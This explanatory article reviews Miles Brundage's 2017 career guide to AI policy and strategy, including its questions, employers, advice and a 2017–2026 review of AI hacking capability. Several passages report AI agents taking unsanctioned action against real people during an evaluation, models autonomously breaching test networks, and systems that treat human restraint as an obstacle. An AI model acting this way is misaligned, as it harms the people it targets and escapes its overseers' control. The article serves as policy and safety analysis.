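# Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy and strategy

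## Who wrote the guide, and the field it described in 2017

Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* is an online career guide for people who want to influence how societies handle artificial intelligence. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours published it in June 2017, when Brundage was a research fellow at Oxford. It covers the questions he thought most needed answers, the jobs where people could work on them, and the study and experience that would qualify someone for those jobs.

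The charity 80,000 Hours takes its name from the rough number of hours in a working life. It is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The charity already had a guide for people considering technical research on making AI safe, and Brundage's was its counterpart for policy. On 20 June the charity posted *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community* on the movement's online forum (80000_Hours, 2017), listing the guide among new pieces for people already "quite involved" in effective altruism.

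Brundage worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that studied what might decide humanity's long-run future, including advanced AI and engineered or natural pandemics. In its April to June update, FHI (2017) described the guide's purpose as expanding "the pipeline of workers for AI strategy". The guide was therefore partly a recruiting document, and FHI was one of the few places that hired for such work. Seventeen people commented on drafts, at least five of them with ties to FHI, though Brundage adds that they do not necessarily agree with everything in the guide.

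The guide's exact publication date is uncertain. An online bibliography dates Brundage (2017), *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, to 7 June. But the companion podcast, Wiblin (2017), *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, came out on 6 June, and in its written introduction Robert Wiblin, then the charity's director of research, describes the guide as recently launched. In the recording, presumably made some time earlier, he calls it forthcoming.

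Brundage came to AI from energy policy. According to his online biography, he took a degree in political science at George Washington University, did several energy policy internships and then spent two years at ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research. He told Wiblin that he moved to AI gradually because it seemed more neglected and could have a very large impact. He gives readers of the guide much the same reasons. In mid-2017 he was still finishing a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, which he completed in 2019.

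By then he had joined OpenAI, where he worked on policy research from 2018 and later advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most or all of the tasks people can. He left in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, as he explained in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies but does not carry them out, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. He was still its executive director in April 2026, when Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* carried an interview with him.

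### The text now online

80,000 Hours has altered the guide since 2017. The page shows no date, but in a notice near the top, 80,000 Hours warns that the article is more than five years old and probably outdated, and links to a newer one.

The later additions in the body of the text are easier to miss. One link sends US citizens to an article on US AI policy that 80,000 Hours first published in January 2019, according to the charity's topic archive. Another leads to a May 2018 podcast with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and the reading list includes a 2022 overview of the field. Small changes continued after that, and the opening link to the US article now has a different title than it had in an earlier copy of Brundage's guide.

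Other passages can only come from 2017. Brundage writes that OpenAI "didn't exist two years ago", which was true in June 2017, since its founders had announced it in December 2015. A note in the reading list refers to the 2018 meeting of We Robot, a conference on robotics and law, as a future event. In the podcast, the two men discuss the guide's suggestion to work at OpenAI or DeepMind, the range of useful disciplines, and the advice to undergraduates to combine a technical subject with a social science, so those parts were in the original, at least in substance. Nothing in the definitions and estimates below points to a later date, although their wording in 2017 may have differed.

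### What counts as AI policy

Brundage defines AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He prefers "societal" to "governmental" because many of the people who make these decisions are not in government. A company that decides whether to release a new system's code is making AI policy as much as a legislature that passes a law on driverless cars. This broad definition affects the career advice, since a job at an AI company can be a policy job.

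AI strategy is the study of the largest of these questions. Brundage's examples are whether control of advanced AI should be concentrated or widely shared, and which research problems deserve priority. He does not strictly separate strategy from policy, and classes most strategic questions as long-term AI policy. The whole field is now usually called AI governance.

Brundage describes short-term AI policy as dealing with issues that society already faces. His examples are liability for driverless car accidents, fairly small-scale displacement of workers, algorithmic bias (automated decisions that treat some groups unfairly) and increasingly automated surveillance. Long-term AI policy deals with issues that arise only with much more advanced AI, or arise to a much greater extent then, particularly if progress is rapid. His examples are the safety risks of AI itself and geopolitical instability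 connected with human-level or superintelligent systems.

"Long-term" here refers both to problems that come later and to problems whose consequences last very long, though the two need not go together. Brundage warns that the distinction between short-term and long-term issues "is not very solid". Advanced AI might arrive sooner than many people expect, and the supposedly long-term issues would then arrive with it. The worst economic effects of AI might take longer to appear than the safety problems. The loss of a modest number of jobs is on the short-term list, but job losses on a larger scale would count as long-term.

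Brundage told Wiblin that in his own research he tried to choose issues that span different time horizons, and gave computer security as an example. Automated hacking and automated defence already existed in 2017, and a recent contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had used such systems. He could not tell whether future problems would be straightforward extensions of current ones or different in kind.

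Brundage keeps the division anyway because he thinks it matters for choosing what to work on. He expects most decisions about the narrow systems of the time to have few very long-lasting effects. He still sees advantages in working on those systems: people gain experience, some of the same policy tools may apply to more powerful systems later, and it is easier for people to be sure that the problem exists and that they are helping. But he concludes that contributions to long-term policy would bring significantly higher benefits, because the stakes are higher and little work has been done on it.

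Brundage estimates that less than 10% of work on AI policy specifically concerned highly capable systems that might exist in the future, while a larger and faster-growing body of work dealt with matters such as driverless cars and drones. He shows no calculation and does not specify whether he means people, papers or money, and his definition of AI policy is so broad that the total is hard to determine. The figure is probably best taken as an insider's impression. FHI pointed to an earlier overview of AI safety funding in which Sebastian Farquhar, a colleague of Brundage's, had found slow growth in strategy work. That finding is consistent with a small field but is not evidence for or against his percentage.

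His conclusion does not depend on the exact figure, because long-term work would still have been the smaller and less developed part if its true share had been 20%. Brundage also wanted recruits, which is a more serious reason for caution. When Wiblin asked whether people might do more good by improving government or forecasting in general, Brundage leaned slightly towards direct work on AI. He then advised listeners to take this "with a grain of salt", since he would like more people to help with the problems he was working on.

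### The case for urgency

80,000 Hours looks for problems that are large, neglected and open to progress, and the guide begins by claiming that AI is all three. Technical research on AI safety had grown dramatically by then. Brundage thought policy was just as important and, by comparison, increasingly neglected. He writes that handling policy badly could lead to disaster even if researchers solved the technical problem of controlling a machine intelligence.

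In the podcast, Brundage explained that safety measures may make an AI system slower, more expensive or less capable. A company or country that fears losing a race then has a motive to skimp on them, however good they are. Researchers can invent a sound method that nobody uses, so someone has to work out how to give developers a reason to adopt it. Brundage also thought technical work could help policy, because cheap and efficient safety methods would make agreements between competitors easier to reach.

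Brundage gives three reasons why this work could not wait. Solutions may take a long time to put into practice. Some questions are easier to deal with while AI is less advanced and fewer opinions and interests are entrenched. Nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive, so advances could be surprisingly sudden.

How much these reasons matter depends on how far off one thinks advanced AI is. In the same months, FHI researchers and their co-authors released a survey of hundreds of AI researchers. FHI summarised the combined answers as a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years, though the uncertainty was large. A central estimate of several decades is compatible with a real chance of advanced AI arriving much earlier, so the possibility of sudden advances is a reason not to assume that slow institutions have plenty of time. The point about hardening interests holds even if progress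 is slow, because Brundage expected governments to see leadership in AI increasingly as a matter of national security, and that could happen long before anyone built a human-level system.

One objection to acting early is that people don't yet know enough and may fix a bad policy in place. Brundage shared some of this worry. He told Wiblin that it was not clear one should "rush into a situation where governments are leading this", because that might feed the arms race that policy ought to prevent. The government measure he was ready to recommend at once was a modest one, that countries should have some people on their own staff who know about AI. The guide treats finding answers as much more urgent than passing laws.

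### How far the field had got

Brundage told Wiblin that AI policy was still at the stage of high-level principles. He said people understood better than they had a few years earlier what they wanted to avoid and what a good proposal would look like, but "we don't yet have anything super actionable".

The progress Brundage could point to was general. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at FHI, models an arms race in which competitors have an incentive to cut corners on safety. Brundage considered it a stark version of the problem and saw reasons for more optimism than its assumptions allowed. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn had set out criteria that a good policy for superintelligent machines should meet. The Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in California earlier in 2017, expressed a shared wish to avoid arms races and spread the benefits of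 AI widely. Wiblin asked whether anyone would follow through on them. Brundage conceded that there was a gap between the principles and action, saying it was not clear what an individual could do to stop an arms race.

When asked which questions mattered most, Brundage sketched one possible mechanism. AI developers might agree that anyone who wanted access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power must submit to safety monitoring and follow best practices. Those who wanted to stay at the cutting edge would then have a selfish reason to take part. He said twice that the example was not fully worked out, and offered it only to show the kind of proposal he wanted to see more of.

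Governments had not made much more progress. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had produced a report on the future of AI in 2016, after four workshops with outside experts, and members of the US Congress had just formed a caucus on AI. But the new Trump administration had not yet nominated a director for the office, and the administration's plans for AI were unknown. Brundage saw a lot of discussion but little institution-building.

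Brundage was still hopeful, because technical AI safety had also been vague a few years earlier. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) helped to give that field a vocabulary and made people take the problem seriously. Concrete research agendas followed, then posts for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Brundage expected AI policy to make a similar transition over the next few years, from broad aims to specific proposals and formal models. The comparison is imperfect, as he partly admits. He thought policy would gain some technical rigour but would always involve relationship-building and qualitative judgement. Political agreements, unlike technical results, also need the consent of rivals.

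A newcomer's most immediate difficulty was finding out what the field already knew. AI policy had no single book to give a beginner, as AI safety had with *Superintelligence*. Brundage hoped that his guide would partly fill the gap, along with a long reading list that Dafoe had compiled for a course on the global politics of AI. Wiblin also observed that much of the latest thinking was not public, partly because academic publication is slow and partly because some people did not want to publicise their views. Brundage confirmed that some of it was in Google Docs that researchers shared among themselves. He advised anyone still interested after reading what was available to write to the people doing the work, who might be able to share what was not online.

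## Choosing a question to work on

Brundage lists dozens of open questions to give newcomers "a flavour" of the work. Four groups of questions are in the body of the guide and the rest are in an appendix. He does not rank the questions or mark the ones that suit a beginner, although some are narrow enough for a dissertation and others could occupy a whole institute. Two people close to him, Nick Beckstead and Carrick Flynn, gave advice on where to start, Beckstead in the guide itself and Flynn in an online post that September. Flynn was much less hopeful about how many people would succeed.

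### Capabilities, computer security and weapons

In the first group of questions, Brundage asks what AI might become able to do and how that would affect society. His examples are systems that could analyse physics papers and propose new experiments, do the same for AI research, predict people's behaviour in detail from surveillance data, or generate text and images to persuade particular groups. He told Wiblin that he wanted to know what was plausible, not necessarily to predict when it would happen, because people can prepare for a type of accident or misuse without knowing its date.

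On computer security, Brundage mainly asks how likely AI is to find vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system) cheaply, reliably and "with more skill than humans". He also asks what the early signs would be, and whether AI would help defenders at about the same time as it helped attackers. He wonders whether governments should subsidise or regulate institutions' computing power if those institutions end up competing on it with the hackers who target them.

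He asks how likely private citizens are to be able to get cheap, damaging autonomous weapons, and when regulators should act to prevent it. He leaves open whether a ban would be good. More capable weapons might be more precise and kill fewer civilians, but they might also make it easier to start a war, and limits could push development underground or towards less responsible groups. He suggests looking for lessons in how countries dealt with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines, which is a natural starting point for a historian or a lawyer.

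### Deciding when a system may run

The fourth group concerns AI systems of very broad scope, whose actions are hard to predict because they can reason creatively about the long term. One danger is the value alignment problem, in which a powerful system might pursue a goal that its designers specified badly. Brundage thinks the result could be a global catastrophe. He also sees a danger in systems whose goals match their users'. His example is a system meant to make money that turns out to break the law, although this was not obvious during development and testing, perhaps even to people who inspected it carefully.

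Someone therefore has to decide when such a system may run. Brundage asks whether developers and governments should agree in advance on what counts as a potentially risky "deployment", when one would be legitimate, and which kinds of agreement are enforceable. He also asks how to encourage them to cooperate, and how to analyse international competition using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

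He does not define a risky deployment. The definition could depend on what a system can do, who may use it or what it can reach, such as the open internet. Deployment usually means release to customers, but a system can do damage before then. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. An agreement that covered only public releases would not have applied to this incident.

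Who may approve a deployment is also an open question. A developer that fears a rival will deploy first has a reason to approve its own system too early, and Brundage was wary of putting governments in charge. He suggested to Wiblin that the leading companies, nonprofits and countries could agree to be cautious in the later stages of development and take time to vet each other's safety procedures. He thought this conceivable because fairly few organisations had most of the computing power and talent, and there was "pretty much no chance" of an unknown individual overtaking them.

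Brundage comes closest to addressing enforcement in a podcast, where he sketched an arrangement in which developers accept safety monitoring in return for access to breakthroughs or computing power. A developer that broke the rules would presumably lose access, so the agreement would not depend on goodwill. But members would have to refuse outsiders even when selling to them was profitable, outsiders would need to have no other supplier, and the monitors would have to be able to notice violations. Brundage left these issues open. Computing power is probably better to withhold than breakthroughs, because it requires physical machines, while a published breakthrough is hard to keep from others.

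Brundage returned to the idea a few months later, in a comment on a draft of Flynn's post. This time he suggested that governments could take the lead by subsidising existing developers, for example with money and access to hardware, if the developers opened themselves to inspection. He presented this as one of many options, with advantages and disadvantages, and warned that detailed proposals were unlikely to hold up while so much was unknown.

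### The questions in the second appendix

The appendix begins with openness, which determines whether developers can withhold a breakthrough. Brundage asks whether an organisation working on AI should publish its papers, release its code and collaborate with outsiders, and whether the answer changes as its work becomes more advanced. Openness could speed up science and reduce the risk that one group gains overwhelming power, but it could also help malicious users and intensify a race to develop AI. He wants organisations to work out principles early, so that they can commit to beneficial openness now without seeming to promise to publish everything later.

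The rest of the appendix describes three risks but leaves readers to turn them into research questions. The first is loss of control. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal might treat human attempts to restrain it as obstacles to overcome. The appendix compares the mildest problems this could cause to those caused by today's computer worms and cybercriminals, and calls the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction "non-negligible".

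People could also gradually lose control of society's direction by handing over more and more decisions to systems that they do not understand and that optimize for imperfect substitutes for what people want, such as profit. Automated discrimination and news feeds that show people only what they already like are possible early examples. Researchers could study these examples in 2017, but they could not yet study superintelligence.

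The last risk concerns the AI systems themselves, some of which might eventually matter morally, as many people think animals do. If a company could copy AI "workers" cheaply, competition might push their wages down to the cost of hardware and electricity. Whether that would be worth preventing depends largely on whether such workers have moral worth, which the appendix leaves undecided.

### Beckstead's advice to try

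The guide's first appendix is an interview with Beckstead, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI. His answers are the closest the guide comes to ranking questions. When asked which three questions he most wanted answered, he first named the deployment problem. Second, he wanted a description of several of the most plausible or important ways that transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) might arrive, and of how companies, governments and researchers could realistically respond to each. Third, he wanted a set of milestones on the way to transformative AI, with the probability of reaching each within 5, 10 and 15 years.

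Beckstead thought that a smart person working alone could plausibly make progress on these, because the field was "not very developed yet". He considered it reasonable for very interested and very self-directed people to spend 50 to 500 hours testing whether they could. A good result would be a paper that gave a clear overview of one topic, or explained a smaller part of it particularly well. He advised people to seek funding if money was the obstacle, and to talk to as many serious thinkers on the subject as possible.

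Beckstead suggested this partly because other routes were lacking. When asked who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy, he said he knew few people who were taking students, and named Allan Dafoe as the best option. A test of up to 500 hours takes much less time than a doctorate, but it is still a lot to ask of someone with a full-time job. Beckstead described the kind of paper he would like to read, but did not otherwise explain how people should judge their own results.

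### Flynn's case for waiting

Flynn had handled most of FHI's recruitment for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, though he wrote the post in a personal capacity. He wanted more people in the field but thought most of them, even extremely talented ones, could not yet contribute directly.

Brundage believed that the most important questions, such as how to prevent arms races or how open research should be, were too large and ill-defined for ordinary research. Most later work had to wait until someone had broken them into questions with clear terms, a task he called disentanglement research. Economists, lawyers and political scientists could then study those questions, and their findings would eventually suggest policies for other people to carry out.

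Few people seemed able to do it. Flynn had tried and failed, and had seen people he considered much more capable struggle. The skill did not seem to accompany other talents, and the only good sign of it he knew was past success. His model was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*.

He thought most concrete proposals should wait too, because early mistakes are hard to undo. It is difficult to reverse a law you have just lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop it. He made exceptions for recommending that governments fund safety research, commit to the common good, avoid arms races and perhaps pay for joint international projects. He also saw immediate work for experts in certain subjects, including Chinese politics and forecasting, and for experienced managers. He thought everyone else should build skills and contacts, try to reach influential positions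 and be ready to act when the direction became clear.

Like Beckstead, Flynn said that people who doubted their ability should pick a question and see how they did. But Beckstead thought an outsider could add something because so little work existed, while Flynn thought the work was so hard because the field lacked settled concepts.

Several readers objected to Flynn's advice to wait. One, who claimed an inside view of policymaking in Washington, pointed out that China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier and that American think tanks were starting AI programmes. This reader argued that if careful people held back, others would write the policies with less thought and gain the reputation that comes from being early. It was also better, the reader said, to make reversible mistakes early, when they do less harm. This is a serious problem for Flynn's position, because he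 worries about early steps by anyone, but his advice could only restrain the people who listened to him.

Another reader doubted that people should start with theory, because AI strategy depends on governments and companies, and outsiders tend to misunderstand how these work. This reader had experience of medicine, and guessed that ten clever people theorising about the medical establishment would produce nonsense that an insider could refute in minutes. On this view, people in junior ministry jobs would be doing research as well as waiting for its results. Flynn also wanted people to take such jobs, so the disagreement was mainly about what they would learn there.

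Other readers could not tell what the skill was. Flynn had partly admitted this problem in an endnote, where his best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". One reader searched the websites of FHI and another research institute for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. Another proposed a one- or two-page essay test that someone could grade, and complained that Flynn had described a problem and then discouraged nearly everyone from helping with it.

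He had asked colleagues for something more useful. Jade Leung, who became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024, suggested modeling one part of the field by setting out its components and how they affect each other. Ben Garfinkel suggested mapping plausible ways AI might develop and working out how the right policies would differ between them. This is nearly the same as Beckstead's second question, so newcomers had at least one concrete task that both sides thought was worth trying.

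Flynn's diagnosis fits some of Brundage's questions much better than others. Nobody could say in 2017 what a risky deployment was, so research on who should approve one had to start by defining it. The question about software vulnerabilities was already clear enough for security experts to work on, and Flynn was one of the people who worked on it.

### Computer security from 2017 to 2026

Brundage had held a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 on how people might misuse AI, and was writing a report on it when he spoke to Wiblin. He was still unsure which bad actors to worry about most. States and companies had the most skill and money, but some of them had to answer to citizens or stakeholders, while individuals did not. He also expected people with few resources to become more capable as AI tools spread.

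*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out a year after the workshop, with 26 authors. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to speed up the discovery of new vulnerabilities by learning from old ones. Attackers, they explained, usually have to choose between many crude attacks and a few careful ones, because careful attacks take skilled labour. An AI system that can do the skilled work cheaply, and that people can copy, makes this choice less necessary. More people can then carry out attacks, and smaller targets become worth attacking. They thought that AI hacking tools might ultimately outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time".

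The guide asked for indicators, and researchers now have several. One is the length of the security tasks that AI can complete alone, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

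Developers have also defined dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. After early tests of the then-unreleased Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

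AISI, which tests models against simulated company networks, published the most striking results on 1 December 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported at the time. The new network, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

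*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could break into a real company this way. They still answer much of the guide's question, because the quickest attack, at least, was cheap, and the attacks were completely reliable in that setting.

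It is harder to settle whether AI finds flaws "with more skill than humans", because breaking into a network doesn't show how a model compares with the best human researchers. A test by the security company Irregular is more relevant because it uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on hard challenges of 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

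Brundage picked a good question. Governments and companies now measure the danger he described in 2017. He and his co-authors were also right that such abilities would spread. In 2026 AISI found that leading open models, which anyone can download, matched the security skills of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. But the guide did not forecast when this would happen, and the strongest evidence arrived well after the five years the 2018 report covered.

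It also left open whether defenders would benefit as much as attackers. Brundage and colleagues analysed the long-term balance between the two in 2018 but did not settle the question, and a test with no active defenders cannot settle it either. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after AISI's results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

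Brundage's idea of subsidising defenders' computing power may be less useful than it seemed. If other runs cost about as much as the quickest one, which cost $50, most organisations could afford to test themselves, provided they had access to such a model. Repairing what they found would be harder. In one fictional scenario in the 2018 report, large companies use AI to secure their systems first, and criminals adopt the same methods a year or two later. Fully updated computers mostly resist their attack, while older phones, laptops and household devices suffer the worst damage.

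## Choosing a job and qualifying for it

Brundage advises readers to work where they could have the most effect on the most important issues, and describes four main roles. Researchers analyse the problems and propose solutions. People inside governments and companies negotiate with colleagues over which solutions are feasible and carry them out. Advocates build support for good solutions, and recruiters persuade people to enter the field and connect them with employers.

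Brundage thought research would probably create more long-term value than advocacy at that point, because there were few good proposals to promote. Advocacy might become critical later, if the best solution needed the consent of many groups. He wanted people with research experience to strongly consider using it on the questions in the guide. Three months later, Flynn gave more restrictive advice in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, telling most people to wait and prepare.

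The four roles leave out the people who keep an organisation running. In his general profile of the risks from AI, written for 80,000 Hours earlier in 2017, Wiblin estimated that around half the staff of even a research organisation do work other than research, such as managing projects, running events or keeping accounts. He thought people underrated these jobs because they are less visible. Flynn reported that FHI alone needed to fill four such posts within a few months, a large number for so small a field.

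### Researchers and practitioners

Most of the detailed advice is about two kinds of job. A policy researcher works out what society should do about AI, and a policy practitioner gets a government or company to do it. One person can do some of both. Practitioners need stronger social skills, and Beckstead adds in the appendix that skill at office politics is likely to be very important for them and less essential for researchers. Researchers need analytical ability, though Wiblin says they almost never need technical skill of the highest level.

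Brundage expected research on short-term issues to achieve less, but he thought many people would need to do it first to gain skills and credibility. It was also available at far more employers. His examples include Oxford University, where academics were studying the future of work; think tanks such as Brookings and RAND; the consulting firm McKinsey; and the US aviation regulator, which dealt with drones. He doesn't name a best employer, but he recommends that someone choosing between universities look for a job close to technical experts, with enough freedom to influence what the organisation studies.

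For practitioners, the right employer depended on the issue. Someone concerned about autonomous weapons could try the US National Security Council, the Defense Department's policy office, the UN's disarmament bodies or the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Brundage regarded jobs in local and state government, and at small companies, mainly as a way to gain experience. He made exceptions for promising startups and for places such as California, whose example other states might follow. He ranked Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI high among employers for practitioners because he expected companies to keep driving AI progress, at least in the near future.

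### The few employers for long-term research

Brundage calls his list of places doing serious long-term research nearly comprehensive. The version now online has nine organisations, but three cannot have been there in June 2017, at least not as he describes them. *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* (Urwitz, 2017) announced the programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on 25 July. *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Dugas, 2018) reported a similar launch at Harvard's Belfer Center in spring 2018. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 as part of FHI.

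The six remaining organisations were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, both at Cambridge; DeepMind and Google Brain, both owned by Google's parent company; OpenAI; and a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. GovAI's entry probably replaced one for FHI, which would make seven. Wiblin's profile has a similar list of centres for long-term policy research, which also includes the Alan Turing Institute in London and Dafoe's group, then at Yale. The online guide recommends DeepMind and OpenAI only for jobs in areas such as safety, policy and security. That limit may also be a later addition, since the profile calls both companies good places to work without specifying types of job.

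Very few employers therefore offered the work that Brundage most wanted people to do. In the podcast, Wiblin said he often met very able people who might contribute a lot but had few places to apply. Brundage replied that they should look more widely and work in a neighbouring area until something opened, for instance as a postdoctoral researcher or in a tech company's general policy team. He thought the field was hard to enter because it was still growing, not because people had been established in it for decades. He expected more jobs to open up, as they had in AI safety, where worries about jobs had deterred some graduate students about three years earlier.

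The forecast was reasonable but not much help to someone who needed a job that year. Brundage called jobs at the AI companies "pretty competitive" and expected competition to ease only a little. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a later career review from 80,000 Hours, says that researchers in the early years had to be among roughly the top 30 people in the field.

Wiblin's profile was more useful to everyone else, because it ranks the options. He advises people who already qualify to do strategy research at a group such as FHI, and others to work on short-term AI issues in a think tank, the military or elsewhere. He advises anyone who can do neither to take the job that best builds skills, contacts and credibility, and wait for an opening.

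### Why practitioners had to stay flexible

Nobody knew which offices would eventually decide policy on advanced AI, because that depended on proposals not yet written. Brundage suggests jobs with cabinets, legislatures, the United Nations, the European Commission and the leading companies. The only fairly specific job he describes is analyst for a relevant committee of the US Congress, such as the one on Science, Space, and Technology.

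Otherwise, he advises practitioners to build career capital (the skills, knowledge, credentials and contacts that make someone more useful in later jobs) and to keep moving towards more senior and relevant posts. The more senior people are in a government or major AI company, the more likely they are to have a say as AI matures. He expected that long-term practice would not become especially critical for years, so people without credentials could spend some of that time learning.

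Wiblin warned that someone following this plan could rise steadily in politics and end up working for a congressional committee that turned out not to matter for AI. Brundage answered that people should be opportunistic and consider "jumping ship" when a committee becomes less relevant. He said one job would not lock anyone in forever, and the experience and political capital would still be useful elsewhere. He also argued that work far from the laboratories was relevant, because governments still frame issues and bring experts together, as the White House had done for its 2016 report on AI.

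The answer is only partly convincing. Someone who moves from one congressional committee to another keeps their knowledge of how Congress works but often loses their seniority, which is where Brundage expected influence to come from. His own example shows how quickly a good position can lose its value, since the White House science office behind that report still had no director under the new president.

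Wiblin also asked about joining the military or the intelligence services to try to limit dangerous uses of AI. Brundage said it would depend on the role, and thought senior policy and strategy jobs would offer more influence than operational ones. He was more positive about arms control and foreign policy, where he considered the AI policy community weak, though he warned that the State Department was a very large bureaucracy too.

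### Study, contacts and experience

AI policy draws on many disciplines, and Brundage advises readers to be familiar with many of them and expert in at least one. Law helps with detailed questions such as liability, while political science covers institutions and earlier arms races. Economics is essential for thinking about the future of work, and game theory can help explain why competitors fail to coordinate. He notes that the field had too few experts in security and intelligence. Undergraduates could combine computer science with political science, public policy or economics.

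Everyone needs to know something about AI itself. Brundage suggests reading roughly three AI papers a week, to learn the vocabulary and to tell real AI news from fake. He also suggests following Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI*. The aim is what he calls interactional expertise, here the ability to pass for an AI researcher in casual conversation at a conference, even without being able to write an original paper. Beginners could take an online course first.

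Reading three papers a week means about 150 a year, which is a lot for someone with another job. Brundage was less demanding in the podcast, where he told Wiblin that people could make some contribution without any specific level of technical knowledge. For example, someone with no technical background could usefully summarise what scholars already knew about surveillance and coercion in authoritarian states, while people with very strong technical skills could work on the game theory of arms races.

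Contacts gave people access to unpublished work and unadvertised jobs. Brundage tells readers to go to conferences and to express interest in organisations with no current vacancy. He told Wiblin that the big AI conferences were open to anyone who could pay for the trip and the ticket, and that FHI hosted many visitors who just wanted to learn about its work.

Books and articles rarely explain who the key people are or which proposals have a chance, so Brundage also urges readers to get experience in or around a government or company. They could intern in Congress, a federal agency or a company's policy division, or work on a political campaign. People in the US who had recently finished a doctorate could apply for a fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places fellows in Congress or the executive branch. For readers in Britain, he suggests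 working for a member of parliament or entering the Civil Service Fast Stream, a graduate training scheme.

The guide's reading list also serves as a test of interest. It ranges from the White House's introductory report to university textbooks on AI, and Brundage suggests trying a few items. If they are all boring, "that's probably a bad sign". He considers it a great sign if readers find the topic important or notice gaps that their own expertise could fill. He adds that the heavier works matter more for research, so giving up on a textbook doesn't rule out a career as a practitioner. The test takes little effort, but it is probably better at ruling people out than at picking them, since many people enjoy reading about a subject without being able to add to it. Beckstead's much longer trial comes closer to measuring ability.

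### From AI into policy, and from policy into AI

One of the two typical career changes Brundage describes is from AI research to policy. Researchers who make this move have technical knowledge that is rare in policy, but lack policy expertise. He recommends that they find a collaborator or team that has it, so that they can contribute while learning. He also advises them to study politics and look over the whole range of issues before choosing one. Brundage finds this move particularly exciting because a person may sometimes influence AI more by changing what an organisation or country does than by working on separate technical projects.

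Someone who comes from another area of policy, as Brundage did, needs to learn about AI. He recommends online or in-person classes in AI, or a master's degree, along with enough reading on AI policy to find a focus. Conferences such as We Robot would help newcomers see how the problems in AI policy differ from the ones they already know.

The advice to policy specialists is easier to follow, because anyone can sign up for an online course, while an AI researcher has to work out what immersion in politics involves. The AAAS fellowship is probably the best solution to this problem in Brundage's material. The guide mentions it only as general experience, but on the podcast with Wiblin he recommended it specifically for people with technical backgrounds, and thought someone from AI would probably be placed somewhere relevant. He conceded that it might not put anyone in exactly the right position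 to solve AI policy problems in the next few months.

### Doing harm by accident

Brundage warns that people working on long-term policy can accidentally do more harm than good. Someone who promotes the idea that AI could give a country a strategic advantage over its rivals, without saying enough about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Poor analysis or sensational claims could discredit the field. Wiblin's profile has both warnings in nearly the same words, so they date from 2017.

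Brundage's warning about arms races is hard to reconcile with some of his career advice. He directs people towards the National Security Council and the Defense Department, where seeking strategic advantage is part of the work and arguing for it may be what gets a newcomer heard. As a safeguard, he advises people to be cautious and to discuss the issues in detail with experts first.

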